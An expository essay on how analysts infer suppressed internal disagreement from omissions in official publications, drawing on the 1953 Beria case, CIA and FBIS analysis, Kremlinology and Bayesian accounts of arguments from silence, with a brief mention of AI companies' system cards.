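# Inferring suppressed internal disagreement from what official and corporate publications leave out

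## What it means to read disagreement from an omission

People who study a closed institution from outside, such as a ruling party or a secretive company, often have little evidence except what it publishes. Some look for what those publications leave out, such as a name missing from a list or a phrase that was there last year. From such gaps they infer that people inside disagree and that the leadership is hiding it. Analysts developed the method by studying German wartime radio and the Soviet press, and outsiders now apply it to the safety documents of AI companies.

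The best-known case of reading disagreement from an omission dates from 1953, less than four months after Stalin's death. On the evening of 27 June, the Soviet leaders went to the Bolshoi Theatre in Moscow to hear a new opera, *The Decembrists*. According to Time's *Purge of the Purger*, published that July, the Moscow newspapers listed the twelve leaders present the next morning. The list left out Lavrenty Beria, first deputy head of the government and minister in charge of the police, and the papers did not explain why. On 10 July the authorities announced that the party had expelled him as an enemy of the people. According to Babel's *71 years ago the bloody Soviet KGB leader Lavrentiy Beria lost his chance to lead the USSR*, a group of generals had arrested him on 26 June, the day before the opera, at a meeting of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee.

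American analysts noticed the gap at once but were unsure what it meant. The CIA's *Soviet Leadership* (1953), a note dated 1 July, said Beria's absence might prove extremely significant, perhaps a sign that he would take the blame for the recent riots in East Germany. It also gave reasons for doubt. He might be in Germany himself, inspecting the security forces; leaders had often missed such occasions before; and the turnover of security ministers in the Soviet republics suggested that his power had lasted through June. The CIA's *Chronology of Recent Events in the Soviet Orbit* (1953) recorded that two other members were missing from the same list, and the analysts explained each of the three absences differently. Bagirov ran Azerbaijan and probably spent most of his time there. Melnikov had fallen from office in Ukraine two weeks earlier.

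The story has become neater with retelling. In *A Murky Reading of Russian Tea Leaves*, the political scientist Charles Gati moved the evening to the day of Stalin's death, changed the opera to *Swan Lake*, and had Beria denounced and shot within hours of a newspaper editorial that mocked the inference. The Soviet authorities announced Beria's execution in December. Gati's version makes the inference look easy, but in June 1953 the CIA could not tell whether Beria had been arrested or had gone to Berlin.

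### The terms

An omission is something that readers had reason to expect in a publication and do not find there. It may be a whole statement, or a phrase that the publisher has dropped or weakened since an earlier version. The expectation comes from a baseline, which is what the same source normally says in the same situation. *Research on Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal CIA memorandum by a specialist at the American broadcast-monitoring service, gives two examples. In 1971 the Chinese foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft, and an analyst could safely assume that no retaliation would follow, because none had followed the other 495. In December 1978 Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that Beijing had not used since its war with India in 1962, and two months later Chinese troops crossed the Vietnamese border. Both texts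 were stern warnings when read alone, so an analyst needed the files of earlier statements to tell them apart.

Selective wording, in which writers state something true but stop short of the fuller statement, is close to omission. The communiqués of 10 July 1953 reported that Beria had lost his posts and that the Supreme Court would consider his case, but they did not say he was under arrest. The CIA's retrospective study *Purge of L.P. Beria* (1954) describes rumours in the West that Beria had escaped and was looking for sanctuary. Journalists gave the rumours some credence because the word "arrested" was missing. Their inference was reasonable but false.

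Recorded dissent is disagreement that the institution itself publishes, for example as a dissenting vote or a footnote. Suppressed disagreement is disagreement within an institution that those in charge keep out of its publications. The two are easy to tell apart in principle. If a committee member argues her case and loses the vote, but the minutes include her objection, her disagreement has not been suppressed.

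Only transcripts, captured files, court evidence or testimony that come out later, sometimes much later, can show what was going on inside at the time. On 8 August 1953, the Supreme Soviet disclosed that the decree removing Beria was dated 26 June. Soviet readers had to wait until 1988 for a published account of the arrest itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria*.

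### Disagreement, purges, concealed facts and concealed incidents

The guess that something had happened to Beria was correct. It is less clear whether his absence was evidence of *disagreement*, because an omission can have several causes and readers tend not to distinguish between them.

Disagreement means that insiders hold different views about what is true or what to do, while a purge is the removal of a person. Quarrels over policy often end in purges, but a leader may also remove a colleague whose policies he shares because the colleague is becoming too strong. The CIA study leaned towards this explanation of Beria's purge. In its account, his colleagues had earlier agreed with some of his policies but moved against him because he seemed to be making a bid for sole power. However, they also sharply curtailed one policy that the analysts associated with him, a milder line towards the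 non-Russian nationalities. Differences of view may therefore have played some part, but nobody could have judged how much from the omission of his name.

A concealed fact is something the institution knows and holds back. Concealment doesn't require disagreement, since everyone inside may agree both about the fact and about hiding it. Beria's arrest was such a fact between 26 June and 10 July, and the men in the state box had good reason to agree not to mention it.

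A concealed incident is an event, such as an accident or a clash, that the institution keeps secret. The Beria case may have involved one too. At least four sources passed on reports or rumours that Beria had moved two divisions of his ministry's troops into the Moscow area, and a restricted party document of December 1953 reportedly added that the army had countered them. None of the five charges the study takes from *Pravda*'s 10 July editorial mentions troops. The analysts qualified their discussion of the move with "if it occurred".

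These distinctions matter because different evidence bears on each. In July 1953, Marshal Zhukov was also rumoured to be under arrest. Soviet newspapers then named him among the guests at a Mongolian embassy reception, and the CIA chronology concluded that the rumours were unfounded. His public appearance could disprove an arrest but could not show whether he disagreed with anybody.

Myron Rush, a former analyst at the monitoring service, drew a related contrast. In Rush, in *A Neglected Source of Evidence*|

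Rush treats Beria's arrest as so sudden that it probably surprised important groups within the leadership itself. The CIA study agrees that Beria's fall was sudden, noting that he appeared to be at the height of his power when he missed the opera. Malenkov's resignation as head of the government in February 1955 is less famous but a better example of disagreement, because it ended a long contention. Rush held that the contenders had left clear evidence of it in texts published before the resignation.

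### The steps of the inference

To get from a missing statement to suppressed disagreement, a reader has to establish five things:

1. The statement was to be expected.
2. It is missing.
3. Someone left it out on purpose.
4. The reason was disagreement.
5. Those in charge had suppressed the disagreement, not settled it.

A man of Beria's rank would normally appear in the Bolshoi list, but leaders sometimes skipped such evenings, so one absence was only mildly surprising.

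Confirming that a statement is missing is easy when the source is a list of twelve names. It is harder when the institution publishes a great deal, because the statement may appear in another document, and harder still when the change is tiny. Rush's example was a single capital letter in Khrushchev's party title, which many Western readers of *Pravda* could easily have missed.

Purpose is harder to prove. Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who had fled Germany, described the difficulty from the censor's side in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1941). A censor who suspects a writer of hiding a forbidden opinion in a clumsy sentence has to prove that the clumsiness was deliberate. To do that, he must show that the writer was working at his usual level when he wrote it, and even great writers make mistakes. An outsider who reads a party communiqué or a company report has the same problem,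 and probably a harder one, because committees working to a deadline leave things out by accident more often than great writers do. The Bolshoi case is more complicated still, because the newspapers' list was accurate. Beria was not in the theatre, and the editors withheld the reason for his absence.

Even a deliberate omission need not come from disagreement, and the reader has to know the source to judge whether it does. Harold Graves, who organised the monitoring service, gave Congress an example of such an inference in 1944. A boy comes home from a fight, and his parents ask who won. He answers that the other boy didn't fight fair, and they know he lost. Graves argued that German atrocity stories could likewise point to military trouble. According to the CIA memorandum, this second inference was less convincing because the congressmen were familiar with small boys but not with German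 radio. Graves would have needed to show them earlier cases in which such stories had covered for defeats.

When readers infer a disagreement, the step they most easily skip is checking whether it is still going on. In April 1953 the new Soviet leadership withdrew the charges in the "doctors' plot", an alleged conspiracy that the authorities had publicised in January. According to another CIA paper, the American embassy in Moscow inferred that some high-level controversy "existed or had recently been concluded". If the controversy was over, the new line was the view that had won, and there may have been no dissenters left to silence. The embassy also thought that Malenkov and Beria were working together harmoniously, but Beria was arrested less than three months later, and Malenkov presented the case against him to the Central Committee.

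Doubt accumulates across the steps. If a reader is certain that the statement is missing and 80 per cent confident of each of the other four steps, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. This is the probability that the omission came about in the way the reader claims. The probability that suppressed disagreement exists may be higher, because an institution can have hidden disagreements even if an editor dropped the sentence by accident.

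### Where the practice came from

The American government began systematically monitoring and analysing foreign broadcasts in 1941, through what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. Graves later recalled that he had no idea how to begin. Someone told him that the analysts should classify and count to be scientific. They did so at first, but soon began drawing inferences without counting. According to the CIA memorandum, they also abandoned an elaborate coding system devised by the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others.

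The German section took its approach from Hans Speier, a sociologist in exile. Before joining the government, he had studied totalitarian communication at the New School for Social Research in New York with Ernst Kris, a Viennese psychoanalyst. *The Night Watchman* (Bessner, 2013) reports that Kris had directed a BBC unit that analysed German broadcasts every week. Speier required his analysts to weigh statements by the speaker's level of authority, so that a minister's remark counted for more than a commentator's. The memorandum traces his approach to Strauss's essay, which appeared in November 1941 in *Social Research*, a journal to which Speier also contributed. Alexander George, one of the wartime analysts, later checked the section's inferences against captured German documents and judged most of them accurate.

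Strauss was writing about authors under persecution. He imagined a historian in a totalitarian state who publishes a passionate attack on liberalism. The historian has to state the liberal view before attacking it, and his statement is brief and rather dull, except for three or four lively sentences at its centre that make the liberal case more compellingly than liberals ever had. Careless readers, and perhaps the censor, see only the attack. Strauss prohibited reading between the lines wherever it would be less exact than not doing so, and he required the reader to start from what the author explicitly states.

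Critics objected that Strauss's doctrine licensed arbitrary interpretation. Schmitt and Shulsky report this objection in *Leo Strauss and the World of Intelligence*, but they defend him. They think the hostility to Strauss was fundamentally political, and that his work was a useful corrective for intelligence analysts who paid too little attention to deception. They may be right, but the objection is stronger against readings of omissions than against Strauss's own practice, because he could at least point to a sentence. Every text leaves out nearly everything, so a reader who can choose freely among the omissions can support almost any theory. The main protection against this is a baseline fixed in advance.

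Strauss's historian hides his meaning from the rulers, whereas Speier's section studied the rulers' own broadcasts. Rush linked the two situations by arguing that the Bolsheviks had learned to write in code while evading the tsar's censors and kept the habit once in power. He called the result esoteric communication, which is published text whose political meaning only part of its audience can grasp. He thought Soviet leaders used it to seek support from the officials below them. Omissions of this kind are signals that somebody is supposed to notice, but others are only traces left by people who would have preferred that nobody noticed.

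Budget cuts had nearly ended the analysts' work by the mid-1940s, but it revived in 1947 with communist media as its subject. The wider study of Soviet leadership politics through small public signs soon became known as Kremlinology. Anthony D'Agostino, in *Kremlinology*, dates the term to the last days of Stalin's rule. He describes how its practitioners studied "protocol evidence", such as the order of names on official lists and the positions of leaders in photographs. But he adds that the most widely respected of them were émigrés with direct experience of the Soviet communists, so even in its best years the field did not rely on omissions alone. Pekingology was the same kind of study applied to the Chinese leadership and its party press.

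The system cards and safety frameworks that AI developers publish now attract similar attention. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release; "model card" is the older name, usually for a shorter document. A safety framework is a set of rules on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Neither has an obvious audience of lower officials looking for coded hints, so a gap in one is more likely to be an unintended trace of disagreement than a deliberate signal, if it means anything.

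## When a silence counts as evidence

Whether an omission is evidence of suppressed disagreement depends on two probabilities. One is the probability of the omission if insiders disagree and those in charge are hiding it. The other is the probability of the same omission if they are hiding no disagreement. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule combines it with what the reader believed beforehand:

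odds of disagreement after the omission = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with D for suppressed disagreement and n for the silence:

P(D | n) / P(not D | n) = P(D) / P(not D) × P(n | D) / P(n | not D)

A probability of 30 per cent is the same as odds of 3 to 7. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 makes disagreement less likely than the reader had thought.

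*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) contrasts a silence that is worthless as evidence with one that is useful. The first involves Bertrand Russell's imagined china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody has evidence against the teapot, but nobody would have any whether it existed or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of evidence is worthless. In the second, someone accuses a partner of having an affair and the partner says nothing. People with some reservations about lying are more likely to deny a false accusation than a true one, so this silence supports the accusation.

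Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that, contrary to the popular motto, absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever someone has looked for evidence that would be more probable if the hypothesis were true. For example, finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has come by. But someone who never looked at the snow learns nothing from having seen no tracks. Neither does someone whose friend covers up bear tracks, because the snow will be smooth with or without a bear. Similarly, once readers know that a press office strikes out every mention of internal debate, they can infer nothing from a missing mention.

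### The historians' conditions

Historians usually argue from silence to show that something did not happen. John Lange set out the conditions for such arguments in 1966, and *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) summarises them. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. Even then, Lange considered the argument suggestive and never conclusive. He hoped that a historian and a probability theorist would work out together how strong it was.

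Timothy McGrew proposed a way to weigh silence as evidence in 2014. According to Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, McGrew asks three questions. If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it? If he noticed it, how probable is it that he recorded it? And if he recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that today's historians know of it? Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly the probability that historians would have a report of the event if it happened.

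Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the event never happened. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, their product is 0.73, so silence has a probability of 0.27 if the event happened and close to 1 if it didn't. The historian's estimate that the event never happened then rises to 1/1.27, or 79 per cent. If each probability is 0.67, the product is only 0.30 and the estimate rises only to 59 per cent.

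Milstead's own example comes from the Victorian critic Walter Cassels. Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later church historian Eusebius never reports Papias as mentioning them. This silence is second-hand, so six conditions must hold, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each has a probability of 0.95, the argument is about as strong as McGrew's example with three probabilities of 0.9. If each has a probability of 0.6, the argument only raises the probability that Papias did not know these Gospels from 50 to about 51 per cent. People who read institutional documents are often in Cassels's position, because an employee's opinion reaches them, if at all, through a manager who summarises it and an editor who decides what to print.

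Some silences are much stronger evidence than others. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, compares the search for rare fossils with the excavation of a settlement. Let α be the probability that searchers find a trace if there is one, and q the probability that a site contains a stray trace even if nobody lived there. If an inhabited site always contains traces, the likelihood ratio in favour of "nobody lived here" after an empty search is (1 − αq) / (1 − α). With q at 0.1, a fossil hunter whose α is 0.1 gets a ratio of 1.1, which is almost no evidence, while an archaeologist who sieves the soil and has an α of 0.8 gets 4.6. Wallach also reports McGrew's view that the strength of an argument from silence has no upper limit in principle, but that such arguments are usually very weak when they rest on historical texts, because writers had many reasons not to mention an event. A newspaper's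 list of the leaders at the opera is closer to the excavation, while a general account of a company's year is closer to the fossil hunt.

### When the conclusion is hidden disagreement

These arguments all infer from silence that something doesn't exist, as when someone sees no tracks and concludes that there is no bear. The reader of a communiqué wants to infer from silence that something does exist and that somebody is hiding it, which changes which silences are useful.

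Silence about disagreement is nearly useless as evidence, because an institution is about equally likely to say nothing whether it is suppressing disagreement or has none. It is more useful to look for the absence of a statement that a united institution would probably have made, such as a statement of agreement. For example, a company whose directors all support a merger will often say that the board recommends it unanimously, so the absence of "unanimously" may suggest that some directors disagreed.

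The historian can also estimate one of the two probabilities easily. Milstead can set the probability of silence, given that the event never happened, close to 1, because writers seldom record events that did not occur. Someone looking for hidden disagreement has to estimate both probabilities. A united board may leave out the word "unanimously" for many reasons, and it is hard for an outsider to know how often it does so. The CIA's innocent explanations for Beria's absence from the opera were reasons to think his absence fairly probable even if nothing was wrong.

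The reader has the publication, so McGrew's question about whether the record survived no longer arises. The other two questions still apply in altered form. Did the drafters know whether their colleagues agreed? If they knew that everyone agreed, would they have said so?

### Bias, knowledge and the cost of lying

Answering the second of those questions requires some account of why people keep quiet. Young and colleagues explain silence as a conflict between what a source would like its audience to believe and what it would cost the source to say something false. Their model is a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with probabilities linking them. It works as follows:

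1. The claim at issue is either true or false.
2. The source's expertise determines its belief. An expert believes the truth, and a source with no expertise has no belief either way.
3. The source's bias has a direction, which is the answer it would like people to accept, and an intensity, which is how far it puts that wish ahead of honesty.
4. The source faces a strict or a loose accuracy constraint. Penalties for false statements, such as fines or a loss of trust, make the constraint stricter.
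5. A source without a strong bias says what it believes, and stays silent if it has no belief. A strongly biased source under a loose constraint says whatever suits it. Under a strict constraint it speaks only if it believes the claim that suits it, and otherwise stays silent.

If the company that wants investors to believe its directors all support the merger has a strong bias and a strict accuracy constraint, then in the model it always stays silent when the claim of unanimity is false. When the claim is true, it stays silent only if it doesn't know its directors' views. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it knows them, silence is five times (1/0.2) as probable when the claim is false as when it is true. If the chance is only 20 per cent, silence is 1.25 times (1/0.8) as probable.

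The accuracy constraint matters when the reader is unsure how biased the source is. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the company is strongly biased and an 80 per cent chance that it knows the directors' views. If the chance of a strict accuracy constraint rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the ratio rises from about 2.8 to about 4. An omission therefore deserves more weight in a document whose writers face penalties for false statements than in a press release, because an institution that lies freely would print the missing statement even if it were false.

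Young and colleagues tested the model on 325 British participants. Each read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament outside the finance department. The question was asked either in parliament, where the participants knew that lying was illegal, or by a journalist in the street. The questioner asked either whether the policy had improved the nation's wealth, which the politician would have liked to confirm, or whether it had worsened the nation's debt. Participants then rated what a listener ought to believe about the policy.

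Participants took a politician's silence about improved wealth or worsened debt as a sign that the policy had failed. They drew this conclusion more firmly when the politician was the minister or was speaking in parliament. The researchers had asked 49 other people how biased, knowledgeable and constrained such politicians would be, and fed their answers into the model. Its predictions accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in the average ratings.

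That figure covers only eight averages, and averaging removes most of the scatter in individual answers. A more serious limit is that the study tested how people reason from silence but could not test whether their conclusions were true, because the tax reform was invented.

The model did less well in another study, with 185 participants. In the scenario, a man called Keith said nothing when someone asked him whether a colleague, Carl, had committed a workplace offence. When Keith was Carl's friend, participants' answers followed the expected pattern. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicted that his silence would help Carl most at an official enquiry and when the two men worked together every day. Participants instead gave the silence more weight at a company party and when Keith rarely saw Carl at work. The researchers suspect that participants were allowing for loyalty, since even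 an enemy may hesitate to get a colleague into trouble. However, they have not been able to reproduce the results by adding loyalty to the model, and they also lost part of the data to a programming error. The model's failure matters here because loyalty to colleagues is one of the more likely reasons insiders keep quiet.

Treating an individual's silence as assent would also be a mistake. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues that the main philosophical account of what people may infer from silence describes an ideal conversation and leaves out the actual situation of marginalised people. A junior reviewer who disagrees but fears for her job may say nothing at a meeting. The minutes will accurately record no objections, but a reader who infers that she agreed will be wrong.

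### Faint praise

Selective wording works in much the same way. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain how a favourable remark can lower a reader's opinion. Suppose James applies to study mathematics at university, and his maths teacher writes only that he is punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, but the teacher must know whether James is good at mathematics, and the reader thinks less of him because the teacher hasn't said that he is.

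*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) distinguishes between asserting a claim, denying it and not mentioning it. Faint praise is damaging when a source is less likely to leave out the claim if it is true than if it is false. This requires a source who knows the answer, would like to give good news and won't lie. In an experiment, 95 students rated whether a university should accept James. Their ratings fell when his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. The same remark had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term, and it raised the ratings when it followed the teacher's praise of his mathematics.

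An official statement that reviewers "examined the plan in depth" is faint praise if readers had reason to expect "approved the plan". They should first check whether the approval appears elsewhere in the document, because if it does, the weaker phrase is not evidence of disagreement. They also need to know that the source normally uses the stronger phrase when it applies. The journalists who took the missing word "arrested" to mean that Beria had escaped seem not to have checked this.

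### Why silence should be bad news, and when it is not

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that, under some conditions, silence is always bad news. Suppose products vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and sellers know the quality of their own goods and can prove it at no cost. If no seller discloses anything, buyers assume the average, 50. Every seller whose quality is above 50 then gains by proving it. Buyers now realise that the silent sellers are all below 50 and assume 25, so the sellers above 25 disclose as well. This continues until only the worst seller, who has nothing to gain by disclosing, stays silent. Economists call the process unravelling. If it applied to agreement inside institutions, every institution except the most divided would publish how united it was.

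Both institutions and firms withhold information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose that half the sellers in the example do not know the quality of their own goods. Unravelling then stops at about 41. The silent sellers include uninformed ones, whose goods average 50, and informed ones hiding poor quality, whose goods average about 21. Buyers value the mixture at about 41, so an informed seller at 40 does better by keeping quiet. If only one seller in ten is uninformed, unravelling continues down to 24. An institution may similarly never have asked its members what they think. If it took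 no vote, it has no unanimous vote to report, so the more plausible it is that no vote was taken, the weaker its silence is as evidence of disagreement.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested disclosure theory in the laboratory with a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

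People who read the publications of closed institutions rarely get feedback of that kind. Soviet readers waited 35 years for an account of Beria's arrest. The experiment therefore suggests that casual readers give silence too little weight. It is weaker evidence about specialists who search documents for gaps, and they may well give it too much. The senders in the game had private information, whereas an institution may have no disagreement to hide.

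### Rival causes of a silence

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes infers that a horse thief was no stranger because the stable dog did not bark. Duncan points out that Holmes rules out none of the alternatives. The dog could have been asleep, drugged (as the stable boy was) or busy with food, and the witnesses could have failed to notice a bark. An institution's silence has at least nine causes other than suppressed disagreement:

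| Cause | How it produces the omission | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The drafters did not know the fact, or did not know what their colleagues thought | Nobody held a vote or a review |
| Irrelevance | The drafters did not think the matter belonged in the document | Comparable institutions leave it out too |
| Template | The standard form has no place for it | The headings are the same every time |
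| Legal advice | Lawyers asked the drafters to remove it | A lawsuit or investigation is under way |
| Trade secrecy | It would have helped competitors | The gap concerns technical or commercial details |
| Security | It would have helped an attacker or an enemy | Similar details are missing throughout |
| Deadline | The drafters ran out of time | The document has other mistakes, or a corrected version follows |
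| Agreed reticence | Everyone inside agreed to keep quiet | Insiders with opposed interests all keep the same silence |
| Settled disagreement | Insiders disagreed, reached a decision and dropped the old wording | Former opponents use the new wording |

It is easy to underrate the possibility that a document omits a topic because its drafters considered it irrelevant. As *Rule 10 for history of philosophy* points out, what readers expect a philosopher to mention depends largely on the readers' own interests. An analyst who studies factions will expect every document to mention them, but its drafters may have been thinking about something else.

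Even a company without internal disagreement can withhold information to protect trade secrets. Economists call information proprietary if releasing it could change the firm's future earnings, and *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers disclose only some of what they know. A silence can also have a legal explanation. Young and colleagues would usually treat "no comment" as silence, but they make an exception for a source with a genuine reason not to speak, such as ongoing legal proceedings.

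Agreed reticence and settled disagreement are the hardest to exclude, because nothing in the document need distinguish them from suppressed disagreement.

### Two omissions with numbers

Suppose that, before opening a company's annual report, a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the company is suppressing internal disagreement. This is a guess at the base rate, or how common serious disagreement is in similar institutions. The report contains no statement that the directors unanimously support the chief executive's plan.

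If the company has been erratic about such statements, the reader might give the omission a probability of 0.6 if there is suppressed disagreement and 0.4 if there is none. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 4.5:7 and raises the estimate from 30 to 39 per cent. If the company nearly always includes the statement, those probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.05. The ratio is then 10, the odds become 30:7, and the estimate rises to 81 per cent. The omission is stronger evidence in the second case, even though suppressed disagreement is slightly *less* likely to produce it, because other causes so rarely do.

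Readers can check their numbers by asking what they would have concluded had the statement been there, because anyone who would have dismissed it as routine cannot treat its absence as significant. At the company that nearly always includes it, the statement has a probability of 0.5 if disagreement is being suppressed and 0.95 otherwise, so finding it should lower the estimate from 30 to about 18 per cent.

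An analyst can correctly infer a disagreement but wrongly conclude that it caused the omission. Suppose the rival causes operate equally often with or without disagreement. At the erratic company, they account for 0.4 of the 0.6 probability of omission when there is disagreement, and the disagreement adds only 0.2. The probability that suppressed disagreement exists is 39 per cent, but the probability that it exists and that the statement would have appeared without it is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.46, or 13 per cent. At the company that nearly always includes the statement, these figures are 81 and 73 per cent.

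The five steps from a missing statement to suppressed disagreement rarely deserve equal confidence. With illustrative numbers that differ from step to step, a reader can see which ones do the most damage:

| Step | Confidence in this step | Confidence in all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Readers had reason to expect the statement | 90% | 90% |
| It is missing from the whole document | 95% | 86% |
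| Someone left it out on purpose | 70% | 60% |
| The reason was disagreement | 50% | 30% |
| Those in charge had suppressed the disagreement, not settled it | 60% | 18% |

The reader has less than a one-in-five chance of having explained the omission correctly. Searching the document again until the reader is certain the statement is missing would raise that chance only to 19 per cent. Evidence about the motive would help far more. If it raised confidence that disagreement was the reason from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of a correct explanation would rise to 32 per cent.

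## Establishing what would normally be said, and testing a departure from it

To build a baseline, a reader needs a file of the source's past statements. According to the CIA memorandum of 1988, some of the American monitoring service's files on communist governments went back 40 years or more. Its analysts had started the most useful files, including one of leaders' statements and one of recurring themes, in the decade after the war. The research staff followed strict rules to keep them accurate and complete. Completeness matters more than size, because someone who has kept only the striking statements cannot tell whether a routine phrase was absent in a given year or just not filed. AI developers have published system cards for only a few years, so the file on any one company is short.

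### What a file adds

The memorandum's two sets of Chinese warnings had very different track records. Between 1958 and 1971 China issued 495 "serious warnings" without retaliating once. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule estimates the probability of it happening in the next trial as (s + 1) / (n + 2). For retaliation after the 496th warning, this gives 1/497, or about 0.2 per cent.

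The December 1978 threats to Vietnam had only one known precedent, from the 1962 war with India. With that single case the rule gives 2/3, but the figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption that every rate is equally likely. The memorandum's author is accordingly more cautious about 1978 than about 1971, when an analyst could "safely assume" that nothing would follow. In 1978 it was only "not rash" to expect an incursion. She also chose the 1978 example knowing that Chinese troops had crossed the border. To find out how well a revived threat predicts military action, an analyst would also have to count the times China revived an old threat and then did nothing, and the memorandum gives no such count.

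A file of past publications is also useful when a familiar phrase disappears or changes. Alice Miller gives an example in *Valedictory* (2018), her last article as general editor of the *China Leadership Monitor*. Premier Zhou Enlai announced the "four modernizations" in December 1964, and for years the Chinese public media always listed them in the same order: agriculture, industry, science and technology, national defence. In February 1981 they suddenly put industry first, and kept to that order afterwards. Because the new order was as consistent as the old one, the change was almost certainly deliberate. But the authorities never explained it, and Miller says that analysts can only speculate about the reason.

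The monitoring service's analysts traditionally explained a departure from an established theme in one of four ways: a change of policy, a controversy over policy, a reaction to changed circumstances, or new propaganda tactics. Only the second is disagreement. The file can show that a departure is real and probably deliberate, but not which of the four explains it.

### Which texts to compare

The wartime analysts weighed statements by the speaker's authority, and analysts of Chinese media weigh articles by type. Miller explains that top leaders, sometimes including the paramount leader, review certain editorials themselves, while minor commentary gets little scrutiny and depends on the author's own caution. A missing phrase therefore deserves more attention in a major editorial. The ranking of article types also changes over time. "Editorial department articles" were once the most authoritative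 kind of comment but have almost disappeared since November 1977, so an analyst using the old ranking could mistake their normal absence during a crisis for a meaningful omission.

Comparing parallel publications helps distinguish an editor's decision from the leadership's. If one newspaper drops a phrase that the others keep, the editor may have been careless, or a faction may have influence over that paper. If all the newspapers drop it on the same day, somebody above them probably told them to. The omission is then more clearly deliberate, but it is poor evidence of a continuing dispute, because a leadership that can make every paper change at once may well have settled the matter.

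Analysts can also compare versions written for different audiences. Where she can, Miller compares what the Chinese media print of a speech or document with the original, which shows exactly what the editors cut. For decades China also had two parallel publishing systems. "Internal" publications went only to authorised readers, and their authors could disagree fairly openly, because the leadership wanted information and competing arguments before it decided. Some had many readers. In the 1970s *Reference News*, an internal daily of translated foreign reports, had a larger circulation than the party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*. Anyone could read the public media, but the party controlled their content and used them to explain its line after the decision. It was therefore normal for *People's Daily* to carry no open argument, and this was not evidence that everyone agreed. The same absence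 from an internal journal would have been more surprising, but outsiders have seen only the copies that scholars happened to collect.

An institution's own rules can also create an expectation about what it will publish. Miller mentions that the party under Xi Jinping has adopted regulations requiring more publicity for meetings and other events. An unreported meeting is a real omission only if officials normally obey these regulations, and the reader needs a file to check whether they do.

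Most of the rules that govern a controlled press are unwritten. Between 1949 and 1951, the monitoring service's analysts wrote reports on their assumptions about how the Soviet media behaved. The 1988 memorandum proposed doing this again. Under glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, more diverse opinions were appearing in print, so analysts could no longer assume that an unusual article was a signal.

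### The Holyoake telegram

Myron Rush, by then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used comparisons of this kind to study Khrushchev's titles, and he said what result would have counted against him. *A Neglected Source of Evidence* describes the study and appeared in the summer 1958 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal.

On 3 November 1955 the Soviet press published a telegram from a New Zealand official named Holyoake, who had addressed Khrushchev as general secretary. That was Stalin's old title, and Khrushchev's was first secretary. Rush wanted to know why the Soviet press had publicized the mistake. He attached no importance to the mistake itself, since a foreigner can easily get a title wrong.

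His hypothesis was that Khrushchev was using Holyoake's error in an effort to acquire Stalin's office and the powers that went with it. Rush deduced two things from this. Stalin's title should have been a highly sensitive subject when he died and afterwards, and Khrushchev's own title should have been more sensitive still. The deductions told him where to look. He was also testing a broader claim, that tiny changes in wording on politically sensitive subjects carry hidden messages. A few weeks of research produced five findings:

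| Finding | Date |
|---|---|
| Stalin's obituaries did not mention that he had been general secretary | March 1953 |
| Soviet newspapers did not mention the title once between his death and the telegram | March 1953 to November 1955 |
| Reference works disagreed about whether Stalin was general secretary until he died or gave up the post in October 1952 | 1953 and 1955 |
| *Pravda* began to capitalise the first letter of Khrushchev's title | 27 May 1955 |
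| The journal *Kommunist* mentioned that Stalin had been general secretary, for the first time since his death | A few weeks after the telegram |

The notes to Rush's *Esoteric Communication in Soviet Politics* (1959) give the dates of the capital letter and of the reference works he compared there, a short philosophical dictionary and an encyclopedic dictionary.

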